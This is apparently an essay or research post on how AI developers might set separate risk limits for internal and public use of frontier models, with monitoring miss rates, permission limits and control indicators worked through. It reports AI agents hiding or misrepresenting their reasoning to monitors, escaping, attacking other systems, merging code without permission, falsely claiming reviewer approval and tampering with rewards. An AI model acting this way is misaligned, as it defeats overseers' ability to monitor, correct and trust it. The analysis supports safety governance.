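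Monitoring may be getting harder too. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Some said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version of it for the monitors. These sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check how often this happens. But OpenAI's own tests give the claim some support, because they found less incriminating information in Astra's chain of thought than in its predecessor's.

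A company can stop internal use at once, which is another argument for leniency, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to each other for months before the attack on Hugging Face. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. OpenAI was able to stop its agents, but its first pause had not prevented another escape.

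A better argument for a looser internal tolerance is that safety researchers need access to a model before anyone knows whether it is safe. Suppose a year of ordinary use would carry a one in 500 chance of catastrophe. A few weeks of testing in an isolated environment would carry a one in 50,000 chance and let researchers fix enough faults to halve the risk of ordinary use. The testing would remove 50 times as much risk as it created, so forbidding it would make everybody less safe. But the developer doesn't need a looser tolerance to allow the testing, because it can count the risks of testing and later use together, and the total is lower than it would be without testing. The argument also applies only to testing, not to running thousands of agents on research that makes the next model more capable.

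Companies also learn from internal use whether a model is fit for release. Trying a product in-house first makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that an AI model can be dangerous before it has any customers. What a company learns in-house also applies to public use only if it tests the model in conditions like those of its real use. Chan doubts that the evaluations companies publish before a release have met this condition.

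### Reasons to be stricter

Internal agents have deeper access than a customer's agents, and their mistakes can pass into later models. Both raise the risk, so a competent estimate should already include them. If a developer doubled its estimate because of this access and then halved its tolerance for the same reason, it would count the access twice.

The lack of outside scrutiny, by contrast, makes the risk estimate less certain. Suppose a developer's middle estimate is a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year for each kind of use. Because outsiders have tested the public product, the developer thinks its true figure is within a factor of three of that estimate in either direction. For internal use, it can only narrow the figure to within a factor of 30. If it spreads the probability evenly over each range on a logarithmic scale, the average chance is about 1.2 in 10,000 for the product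 and 4.4 in 10,000 for internal use. Under the same tolerance, the developer would have to be much more careful with the internal agents, or let outsiders examine them and narrow the range.

The remaining argument for a stricter tolerance for internal use is that the public gets no product in return for the risk. Unlike the arguments about access and scrutiny, this one directly concerns how much risk is acceptable, since people often accept more risk from things that benefit them. Users benefit from a public model now, but they benefit from an agent that works on its successor only if a later product goes on sale.

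But outsiders can benefit from a model they can't use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Safety research can benefit outsiders too. The argument is most convincing for research on making models more capable, where much of the gain may go to the company itself. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company can automate its own research and extend its lead. That is a good reason to accept less risk from capabilities research, whether or not the model doing it is also on sale.

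### Only released models for AI research

In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposed that AI companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research and development. He argues that the delay between internal use and release hides progress from the public and needlessly worsens the race between companies.

Brinton measured the gap with data from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about five points ahead of its best public one on the company's capability index. If 1.5 points equal about a month of progress, as Mowshowitz estimated for Model 2, Anthropic's researchers were using models more than three months ahead of the public's.

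Brinton says the rule would be clear, leave the companies' revenue mostly intact and let the United States keep its lead over China. He concedes that it would not slow AI development enough on its own.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar proposal on 2 December. Amodei had suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to build its successor. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first. He considers AI research by far the most dangerous use of these models. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping a customer make a biological weapon, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents poisoning the training data for the next model. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, argues more simply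 that a company should take the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

Whether a model that is unfit for release is also unfit for internal use depends on why it is unfit. If it deceives its users or breaks out of its test environment, it is at least as dangerous in a research cluster, and the company shouldn't use it there. But some models are unfit only because a determined stranger could trick them into giving dangerous advice. A company might reasonably let vetted engineers write code with such a model. Public use is also harder to monitor in some ways, because there are millions of customers, some of whom are trying to defeat the monitoring, and the company can't constantly interrupt the honest ones. It can interrupt its own agents more often.

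Both proposals would have costs:

- A company that wanted a new model for research would have a reason to release it early, perhaps before its protections against misuse were ready.
- Safety researchers could not study an unreleased model if the rule covered all research. An exemption for testing would solve this, but the company might then describe other work as testing.
- A public model that speeds up AI research would help every rival, including foreign companies that the rule didn't bind.

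Patel answers the last of these by suggesting that the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. But then 90 days of public use would reveal little about how the model behaves as a researcher. The public might discover that it lies about its work in general, which would be valuable, but not that it sabotages training code.

Companies could also technically comply with the rule through a token release, such as offering the model to a few customers at a very high price. The rule would need a minimum number of users or some other test of real availability.

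Patel and Brinton are right that a company should have to explain why it uses a model it considers unfit for the public. An automatic ban seems too crude, because the explanation will sometimes be good. Using a model for internal research may be acceptable if the company is withholding it from the public because the filters against biological misuse are unfinished, but not if the company can't tell when the model is deceiving it.

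### One tolerance, different safeguards

Anthropic's public position is closest to a common standard for both kinds of use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Axios in November 2026, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) likewise calls for safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. It was published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Neither Anthropic nor Toh specifies an acceptable level of risk, so both positions could fit a strict tolerance or a very lax one.

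*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to derive different safeguards from one tolerance. It pairs each key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, with a "key control indicator" that measures how well a safeguard works. Once a company has set its tolerance and measured the risk indicator, it can calculate how effective the safeguard must be.

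Suppose a developer sets its total tolerance for catastrophe at one in 500 a year and splits it equally between public and internal use, allowing each a risk of one in 1,000. It expects agents to make two dangerous attempts a year in the public product and ten inside the company, where they do more sensitive work. Each attempt has a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody stops it. To stay within the limits, the developer must stop 95% of the attempts in the public product and 99% of those inside the company. For misuse by people, internal use could easily be the one that needs weaker safeguards, as in the example of the unfiltered model.

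The split doesn't have to be equal, and the developer could give internal use a larger or smaller share. The people at risk are affected mainly by the total. But a limit on the total alone would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can see much of what happens with a public product and very little of what happens inside the company. A developer could let internal risk take up nearly the whole allowance without anyone noticing. A separate limit on internal risk makes that harder, just as a bank limits each trading desk so that no single desk can use up all the risk the bank is willing to take.

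Graded access is a safeguard particularly suited to internal use. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies decide who may use an advanced internal model, and under what conditions, based on each person's needs and possibly their security clearance. A small Internal Deployment Team would monitor use and enforce the rules, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions. Stix and colleagues also want companies to test for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, before internal use begins.

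Graded access resolves part of the conflict between leniency and strictness. For example, 30 safety researchers could have an unfiltered copy of a new model in an isolated environment while 3,000 engineers waited for a filtered one. The researchers would get the access they need without the developer relaxing its rules for everyone. The developer also has to decide which agents may use the model, because an agent can call other models, and one engineer may direct hundreds of agents. If those agents all inherit the engineer's permissions, the model could be doing a lot of work even when only a few people are approved to use it.

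### How unequal limits encourage companies to hold models back

If a company has a strict risk limit for public products and a loose one for internal use, it has a reason to keep its best models to itself. Suppose a new model carries a one in 2,000 risk of catastrophe in either use, and the company accepts a risk of one in 1,000 for internal use but only one in 10,000 for public use. Its researchers can use the model immediately, while the public must wait until better safeguards cut the risk by a factor of five.

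The delay between internal use and public release can grow with each new model. Suppose internal agents help the company finish a new model every three months, but the safeguards for each release take four months and the team can work on only one release at a time. The public then falls another month behind with each model. The company could skip some releases to catch up, but its researchers would still always have a better model than the public.

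Companies already have other reasons to hold models back, and Patel expects these to grow. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model for tasks such as designing slides, which its own researchers may not need. It may also fear a political backlash if each release threatens more people's jobs. The revenue from today's products may seem small compared with the reward for being first to build a far more capable system. Stix and colleagues had warned in 2025 that companies might reduce their public releases to gain a competitive advantage.

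Patel adds that as progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger gap in ability. At 1.5 points a month, a three-month delay leaves the public 4.5 points behind. If the pace doubled, the same delay would leave it nine points behind.

Some employees now want to make this arrangement permanent. Mills reports that people at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere have debated whether to reserve the most advanced future models for internal use. The companies could still offer outsiders more limited products for business, science and mathematics. There has also been debate about whether to train new models at all. Some insiders think researchers can find ways to control the strongest models, while others are not convinced.

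Keeping models internal would reduce the danger from customers who want to build weapons. But if the companies can't control the models, as some of the same insiders say, keeping them internal would leave the models running where they could do the most damage to later ones. Stopping new training would be a more consistent response to that fear, though it would also mean giving up the most.

Using the same tolerance for internal and public use would remove one reason to hold models back from release, but the expense of releasing them and the fear of a backlash would remain. A stricter limit on internal use than on public use would also cause trouble, because a company might release a model early and then do its research with the public version.

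### Who may accept the risk?

"Risk appetite" is a natural phrase for a bank because the first losses fall on its shareholders, who hope to profit from the risk. Others lose money when the bank fails, as the deposit insurance fund did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. This is one reason regulators tell banks how much capital to hold instead of leaving the decision to the directors. An AI company's shareholders likewise bear the loss when its agent crashes a training run or deletes the company's own files, and the company can accept as much of that risk as it likes.

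Customers choose to use a public product, and somebody who gives an agent access to her own files has accepted some risk to those files. That consent can justify more tolerance for minor harm to customers. But most victims of a catastrophe such as a pandemic would have had no say, whether the model that helped to cause it was public or internal, and no AI company could compensate them. Consent therefore can't justify tolerating a different risk of catastrophe from public use than from internal use.

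Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and conclude that regulators should in principle set it through a democratic process. Their model is aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than Boeing or Airbus, set the limit on catastrophic failures. Koessler and colleagues noted that governments also know more than companies about potential attackers.

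Regulators would have to enforce a figure that nobody can yet measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify, and that it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk of losing control of AI even for the next few months. A legal limit of one in 10,000 a year would achieve little if a company could meet it by submitting a lower guess. Regulators could still set the tolerance first and demand evidence, then refuse permission when the evidence was poor.

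Legislators have been slow to do even this. New York's came closest, with a ban on "unreasonable" risk that they later removed. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer's choice of safeguards implies a risk tolerance, but most outsiders can't work out what it is. They want developers, until regulators act, to state their tolerances openly, consult the public, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

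In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for companies to act first. He argues that a responsible company can lead its rivals to follow its example, since they compete for the same recruits and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start on the legislation he wants, which would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. His five principles do not include a legal ceiling on the probability of harm.

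There is some evidence for this view. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators before the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. But Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. A leading company may also set a tolerance that suits its own plans, and legislators may then adopt it because no other figure is available. Several employees told Axios they feared their executives would choose profits over safety.

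A company's own figure for tolerable risk should therefore be treated as a disclosure that others can challenge, not as permission to impose the risk. As an illustration, Campos and colleagues use a tolerance of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that would allow a 65% chance of at least one such attack. Many voters would probably reject that risk, but they can do so only if they have seen the figure.

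## What would a statement with two separate limits look like?

A statement with two limits could be very short. Suppose the directors of an invented AI developer approve this one:

> The company accepts a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year that its models cause a catastrophe, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or £20 billion of damage that would not have happened without them. It allows 6 in 100,000 for internal use and 4 in 100,000 for public products. A catastrophe counts in the year of the act that led to it, even if the harm comes later.

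Every figure for this developer in this example is invented. The definition of a catastrophe is close to the one in Britain's National Risk Register, which sets the level at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, cites that definition in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

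Each limit covers a year of activity across all the company's models. The Forum warns of "risk creep", in which several models each add a little risk but none crosses a threshold on its own. If every release adds a 1 in 100,000 risk, the fifth puts the invented developer over its public limit, even if it is no more dangerous than the other four. The Forum also notes that a fixed standard could hold a developer back while rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

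### From the internal limit to the agents

To use the internal limit, the developer has to connect it to things its staff can control, much as a bank turns its total into limits for each desk. It does this with four invented estimates:

| Invented estimate | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at work all year | 30,000 | 30,000 agent-years |
| Serious unauthorised attempts per agent-year | 0.001 | 30 attempts a year |
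| Share of attempts that monitoring misses | 2% | 0.6 missed attempts a year |
| Share of missed attempts that end in catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 6 in 100,000 a year |

This uses the whole internal share. If the developer doubled its fleet to 60,000 agents, the risk would be 12 in 100,000, more than it accepts from internal and public use together. To run 60,000 agents within the internal limit, it would have to halve the miss rate to 1% or halve one of the other two rates.

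The last estimate is little more than a guess, but the trade-off between agents and monitoring doesn't depend on it. Doubling the number of agents under the same monitoring doubles the risk, whatever share of missed attempts ends in catastrophe. A developer who doesn't trust the figure of 6 in 100,000 could still use the calculation to stop the risk from growing.

The developer can test the miss rate by staging attempts and counting how many its monitors catch. It needs about 150 staged attempts without a miss to support a rate of 2%, and about 300 to support 1%, by the 3/n rule. Staging that many is feasible, though real attempts may be harder to catch.

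A miss rate of 2% is demanding by current standards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. A 6% miss rate would put the invented developer at 18 in 100,000, three times its internal limit. The comparison is loose because Anthropic uses the system to find misuse, alongside other safeguards, and the stronger classifier must miss some cases too. Two independent layers that each missed 6% would together miss 0.36%.

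Better detection also tends to produce more false alarms. Anthropic's system wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If the hypothetical developer's 30,000 agents each did 50 tasks a day, a 1% rate would produce about 15,000 false alarms daily, which people or automated systems would have to review.

The number of attempts depends heavily on what counts as serious. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% severe cases of overstating success. Some agents merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. At a 2% rate, an agent that worked through 1,000 sessions a year would have 20 severe evasions a year, 20,000 times the invented rate of serious attempts.

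Most of those evasions could never have led to a catastrophe. A developer could include them, but would then need to use a much smaller estimate of the share that lead to catastrophe. Either choice works if the developer makes it before counting starts. Otherwise staff could end a breach by narrowing the definition, as JPMorgan ended one by changing its model.

### When every copy fails together

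The calculation so far treats the agents as if each one failed separately. Suppose there is also a 1% chance in a year that the developer's model is misaligned in a way that all its copies share, and a 1% chance that the safeguards then fail. Both figures are invented. The risk of catastrophe from this route is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. It exceeds the internal share on its own and uses up the company's entire tolerance. With the separate failures included, the internal risk is about 16 in 100,000.

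A limit on fleet size does little to reduce the risk from a shared failure. If the developer cut its fleet from 30,000 agents to 3,000, the risk from separate failures would fall from 6 in 100,000 to 0.6, but the risk from a shared failure would stay at 10. A smaller fleet might be easier to shut down, which would reduce the chance that the safeguards fail, but it would not make the model less likely to be misaligned.

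The developer could get back within its limit by running 10,000 agents and cutting the chance that the safeguards fail from 1% to 0.4%. The agents would then use 2 in 100,000 of the limit, and the shared risk would use the other 4. The developer would also have to watch how many new models it deploys, because the shared risk depends more on the number of models than on the number of agents. If each new model has its own 1% chance of a shared flaw, four new models in a year carry a shared risk of about 16 in 100,000, even with the better safeguards.

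Anthropic's own judgements suggest that a 1% chance of the safeguards failing is optimistic. In its August risk report, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have unknown, severe misalignment across a wide range of situations. But if they do, it thinks catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1%, "somewhat likely" means 60%, and such a model has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing stops it. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000. These numbers are invented too, but a reader needs some estimate like this to compare Anthropic's words with a limit.

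The incidents of 2026 included both kinds of failure. Anthropic found that in each of the four intrusions during its security tests, one copy of Claude had acted alone, without trying to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. That looks like separate failure, although the tests all came from one partner. When researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Other copies in the same position might well do the same. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

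Training is one source of flaws shared by every copy of a model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in these simulations.

A training flaw can weaken the safeguards as well. Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought, because doing so can teach a model to hide its reasoning, but it found that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its runs. A model that had learned both to cheat and to hide it would probably have much more than a 1% chance of getting past the monitors. If the chance were 10%, the invented developer's shared risk would be 1 in 1,000.

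### Limits on permissions

Permissions affect both kinds of risk, but a limit on fleet size doesn't account for them. Suppose only 300 of the invented developer's 30,000 agents can change training code or reach model weights, and only they could cause a catastrophe. For the average across the fleet to be 1 in 10,000, one in 100 of these agents' missed attempts must end in catastrophe. If the developer gives another 300 agents the same access, the risk doubles to 12 in 100,000 while the fleet stays the same size. So the developer needs a limit on the number of agents with that access, and it can probably be relaxed about the other 29,700.

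The risk from a shared flaw depends more on the copies' combined permissions. Safety engineers sometimes set goals such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life" (an example from Ziosi and colleagues). The equivalent for internal agents would be that no flaw in one model should be enough to cause a catastrophe. For instance, a developer could forbid copies of the same model from both writing and approving training code.

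The same rule would apply to monitoring. Self-assessment makes sense when the suspect is a customer, because Claude is judging someone else's request. If the suspect is Claude, it would be assessing its own actions, so the developer would need a different model or a person, preferably both, to check the assessment.

### Pairing risks with controls

Campos and colleagues turn a tolerance into "if-then" rules like these by pairing key risk indicators with key control indicators. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. In the invented example, a tolerance of 6 in 100,000 and a fleet of 30,000 agents require a miss rate of 2%. With the same tolerance and 120,000 agents, the miss rate would have to be 0.5%.

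Campos and colleagues give their own example, which is also fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must secure it to a specified level to keep the yearly chance of a defined economic loss below 1%. They concede that linking a score to a risk in this way is still hard. They suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to make a real attack, say, 10 percentage points more likely to succeed, and then building the test from those tasks.

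Campos and colleagues divide control indicators into three types. Containment indicators measure how hard it is for someone to steal a model or for the model to escape. Deployment indicators measure protection against misuse and accidents. Assurance indicators measure positive evidence that a model capable of great harm won't cause it, such as how much of its internal workings researchers can explain. The invented developer needs assurance for its 1% chance of shared misalignment, but the science of assurance is the weakest of the three. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that gave strong assurance for large language models.

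The developer pairs its fleet size with the share of agents' actions it monitors, and its models' ability to deceive with the share of staged attempts it detects. It needs both controls because an attempt goes unnoticed if no monitor reads it or if the monitor fails to recognise it. If monitors read a share *k* of the actions and recognise a share *d* of the attempts they read, the miss rate is

m = 1 − kd.

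If 99% of actions are monitored and the monitors catch 99% of what they should flag, the miss rate is just under 2%. If only 95% of actions are monitored, the miss rate is at least 5%, however good the monitors are. One of Anthropic's monitors reads only a quarter of the actions, so the miss rate there is at least 75% unless other checks cover the rest.

Permissions go with independent approval of the changes that privileged agents make, and the incident rate goes with the time staff take to stop an agent after an alert. The developer then sets these invented levels:

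| Indicator | Early warning and response | Hard limit and response |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at work | 24,000: stage 300 attempts to see whether a 1% miss rate is achievable | 30,000: start no agent until another stops |
| Share of actions monitored | 99.5%: find the gap within a day | 99%: pause the unmonitored agents at once |
| Serious attempts detected in a quarter | 12: look for a shared cause | 15: stop that type of work until staff find the cause |
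| Agents that can change training code or reach weights | 240: a senior manager approves each addition | 300: grant no more access |
| Tests in which the model hides a side task from investigators | 10%: repeat the staged attempts using this model | 20%: remove the model from training work until detection meets a stricter target |

The last indicator measures a narrow kind of capability. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview examines the model's ability to reason opaquely, keep secrets and act carefully and decisively. These abilities are more directly relevant to the miss rate than a general index is. A model could become much better at keeping secrets without improving on the general index.

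The gap between a warning and a limit depends on how fast the indicator can change. If the fleet grows by 10% a month, it will go from 24,000 agents to 30,000 in a little over two months, which should be enough time to stage 300 attempts. But permissions can change in seconds, so a warning at 240 may come too late. The developer should build the limit of 300 into the software that grants access, so nobody can exceed it by mistake.

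The limits on attempts have to allow for chance. At the assumed rate, the developer would detect about seven attempts a quarter. By chance alone, it would detect 12 or more in about 7% of quarters and 15 or more in less than 1%. If the true rate doubled, detections would reach the warning level in about four quarters out of five. A hard limit of eight would detect a doubling sooner, but it would also stop work in many quarters when the rate hadn't changed, and staff would learn to ignore it.

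If the developer can't bring a control up to the required level, Campos and colleagues say it should pause development until it can. They add that developers often have few safeguards to choose from, so in practice they have to adjust the model's capabilities instead. With internal agents, the developer has more to adjust, including the number of agents, their permissions and the kind of work they do.

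### A lapse in monitoring

Campos and colleagues also describe a tolerance as a risk "budget" that a developer can draw on. This helps when a control fails temporarily. Suppose 3,000 of the invented developer's agents, a tenth of the fleet, run without monitoring throughout June. They would make 0.25 serious attempts on average, all of them missed, adding a risk of 2.5 in 100,000. That is about 40% of the year's internal allowance. An eleven-month lapse would use more than four times the allowance.

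By the end of June the developer has also used half its allowance on normal work. It has about 0.55 in 100,000 left, enough to run 5,500 agents until December. This penalty is harsh, but the developer can reasonably reduce it if it kept the agents' records. Staff can search the records for attempts. If they find none, and the search is as good as the missing monitoring would have been, the developer can restore most of the allowance.

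### What Anthropic already measures

Several of Anthropic's security measures in 2026 produced numbers that a company could use as indicators. In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that took priority over research where necessary. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and made internal services verify one another's identity.

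A company can count the accounts with standing access, the clusters without a default block and the services that skip verification, then set a limit on each. These counts don't give the probability of a catastrophe, but they help show how far an agent could get after a missed attempt. The 1 in 10,000 figure in the invented example is an estimate of this, and it has less evidence behind it than the other estimates.

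Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set criteria for each team to meet before returning to its previous job. Most teams had met them by early summer. This resembles a good response to a breach, because the extra work ends when the company reaches a target. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

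Given the experiment with the 80 flawed environments, the share of flawed environments in a training run could serve as another rough indicator of shared misalignment. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, and during the freeze it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them. The count needs checking, though, because human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. A developer could have a second reviewer examine a sample of dismissed warnings and set a limit on the share that were wrongly dismissed.

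In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave public figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Computing power may be a better basis for a fleet limit than a count of agents, because one agent can work for an hour or all year and can start other agents to help. A developer limited to 30,000 agents could have each one do twice as much work without exceeding the limit.

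The share of use that a company monitors is the hardest quantity to measure honestly, because the company has to know about all the use. Anthropic's security work in the spring missed its tests of models, especially those that other organisations ran. When Anthropic first searched for intrusions, it left out a set of records that it didn't realise involved internet access, including the January intrusion. Its wider search began with a scan for signs such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records the scan flagged.

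Other lapses had a similar cause. The lapse in biological filters that The Next Web reported affected about 400,000 exchanges with contractors a day. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A company can report that it monitors 99% of agent use and be badly wrong because it left a whole category out of the total. One check is to compare the computing power used by its monitored agents with the total used by its models, and to explain any large difference.

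### Charging research for future products

Internal agents can also cause harm through the products they help build. If the hypothetical developer ignored this, its research department could save time by skipping checks on training data, and the product department would bear the added risk. To prevent this, the developer can count the risk toward the internal limit when the research agents do the work.

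Suppose there is a 1% chance in a year that research agents introduce a dangerous flaw into the next model, a 5% chance that the flaw survives the checks before release, and a 2% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. These figures are invented as well. The charge is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. That leaves 5 in 100,000 for the direct risks of internal use. If shared failures are set aside for simplicity, the developer can run 25,000 agents instead of 30,000.

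The charge gives researchers a reason to care about the product, because without it, adding a check would only slow them down. If they add a check that halves the flaw's chance of surviving, the charge falls by half and they can run another 2,500 agents.

The product department must leave this risk out of its own figure, or the company will count it twice. A simple rule is to count flaws introduced by research's agents towards the research limit, and to count misuse by customers and harm that agents cause in customers' systems towards the product limit. People will argue about how the rule applies to some cases. For example, if a customer's agent deletes a hospital's records, it may be unclear whether the cause was a flaw from training or the customer's instructions. The directors can assign such cases to either limit, as long as each case counts only once towards the total.

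Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of later models could compound, so the charge may have to cover several generations. If a flaw has a 5% chance of surviving from each model to the next, later generations add very little to the charge. If the chance is 50%, they double it.

To estimate the charge, a developer needs a record of which models helped build which others. Delaney and colleagues note that companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must already describe to regulators how they use a model to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. The records used for those descriptions would be a good starting point.

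Research can also reduce future risk, and its managers will want credit for that. A developer should be wary of giving credit in advance, since almost any project can promise to make later models safer. It could wait until measurements show that a control has improved. If a research team cuts the miss rate from 2% to 1%, the company can run twice as many agents without any special allowance.

### When an internal model is released

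Releasing a model doesn't create any new allowance, because staff normally keep using it, so the internal risk remains, and public use adds to the public total. Suppose the invented developer's existing products carry a risk of 3 in 100,000 and the new model would add 2, bringing the public total to 5, above the limit of 4. The developer could strengthen the new model's safeguards until it added only 1, or withdraw an older product that carries a risk of 1. Withdrawing an older model won't work if the developer has published its weights, because copies will remain in use.

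The directors could also move 1 in 100,000 from internal use to public products. The research department would then have to reduce its risk by the same amount, so the total risk to outsiders would stay at 1 in 10,000. But if managers could move allowance freely in both directions, the two limits would work as a single limit. A developer could hold back a release and use the unused public allowance to run more agents in secret. It seems best to let managers move allowance to public products, where outsiders can see more of what happens, but to require a published decision by the directors before any is moved to internal use.

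The risk from flaws that research agents introduce should still count against the internal limit after release. Otherwise the research department could remove that risk from its total by releasing the model.

Release also brings new evidence about the risk of internal use. If customers discover that the model hides its failures, the developer should raise its risk estimate for the copies working on its own training code the same day. A shared flaw can cause a catastrophe through either use, so the directors need a combined risk figure as well as the two separate ones. If there is a 1% chance of such a flaw, and the flaw would then have a 1% chance of getting past the internal safeguards and a 0.5% chance of getting past the public ones, the combined risk could be as high as 1.5 in 10,000. The product department could not bring this within the total limit by itself, because even perfect public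 safeguards would leave a risk of 1 in 10,000 from internal use, which is the whole tolerance before counting any other risk. Perfect internal safeguards would leave a risk of 5 in 100,000 from public use, which is within the total limit but above the public one.

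## What would make a stated limit hold?

The invented developer's limits would be worth little if its managers could rewrite or ignore them once following them became expensive. The closest real test is Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic revised the threshold twice in 2026 and declared in November that it had met the threshold, but its policy did not then require it to stop any work. The threshold concerns the pace of AI progress rather than the probability of a harm, but it can fail in the same ways as a bank's limit.

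### Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, the threshold covered AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. In its risk report that month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from full automation and rated the risk "very low".

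METR reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion but not with the evidence. It found the survey of 16 staff too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and each answer accounted for about six percentage points. METR also objected that AI could speed up research considerably before it could replace the researchers. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the work. Much of Anthropic's other evidence was unpublished, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

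In April and again in July, Anthropic changed how it would measure the threshold. Under the July version, either of two developments would meet it. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automated research is plausibly a substantial part of the cause and further acceleration seems likely. The new pace must be twice both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended pace it saw before AI was helping much.

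Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

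Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate that METR published in November with its broader assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

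METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The case that it had was stronger by the autumn. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, based on METR's findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

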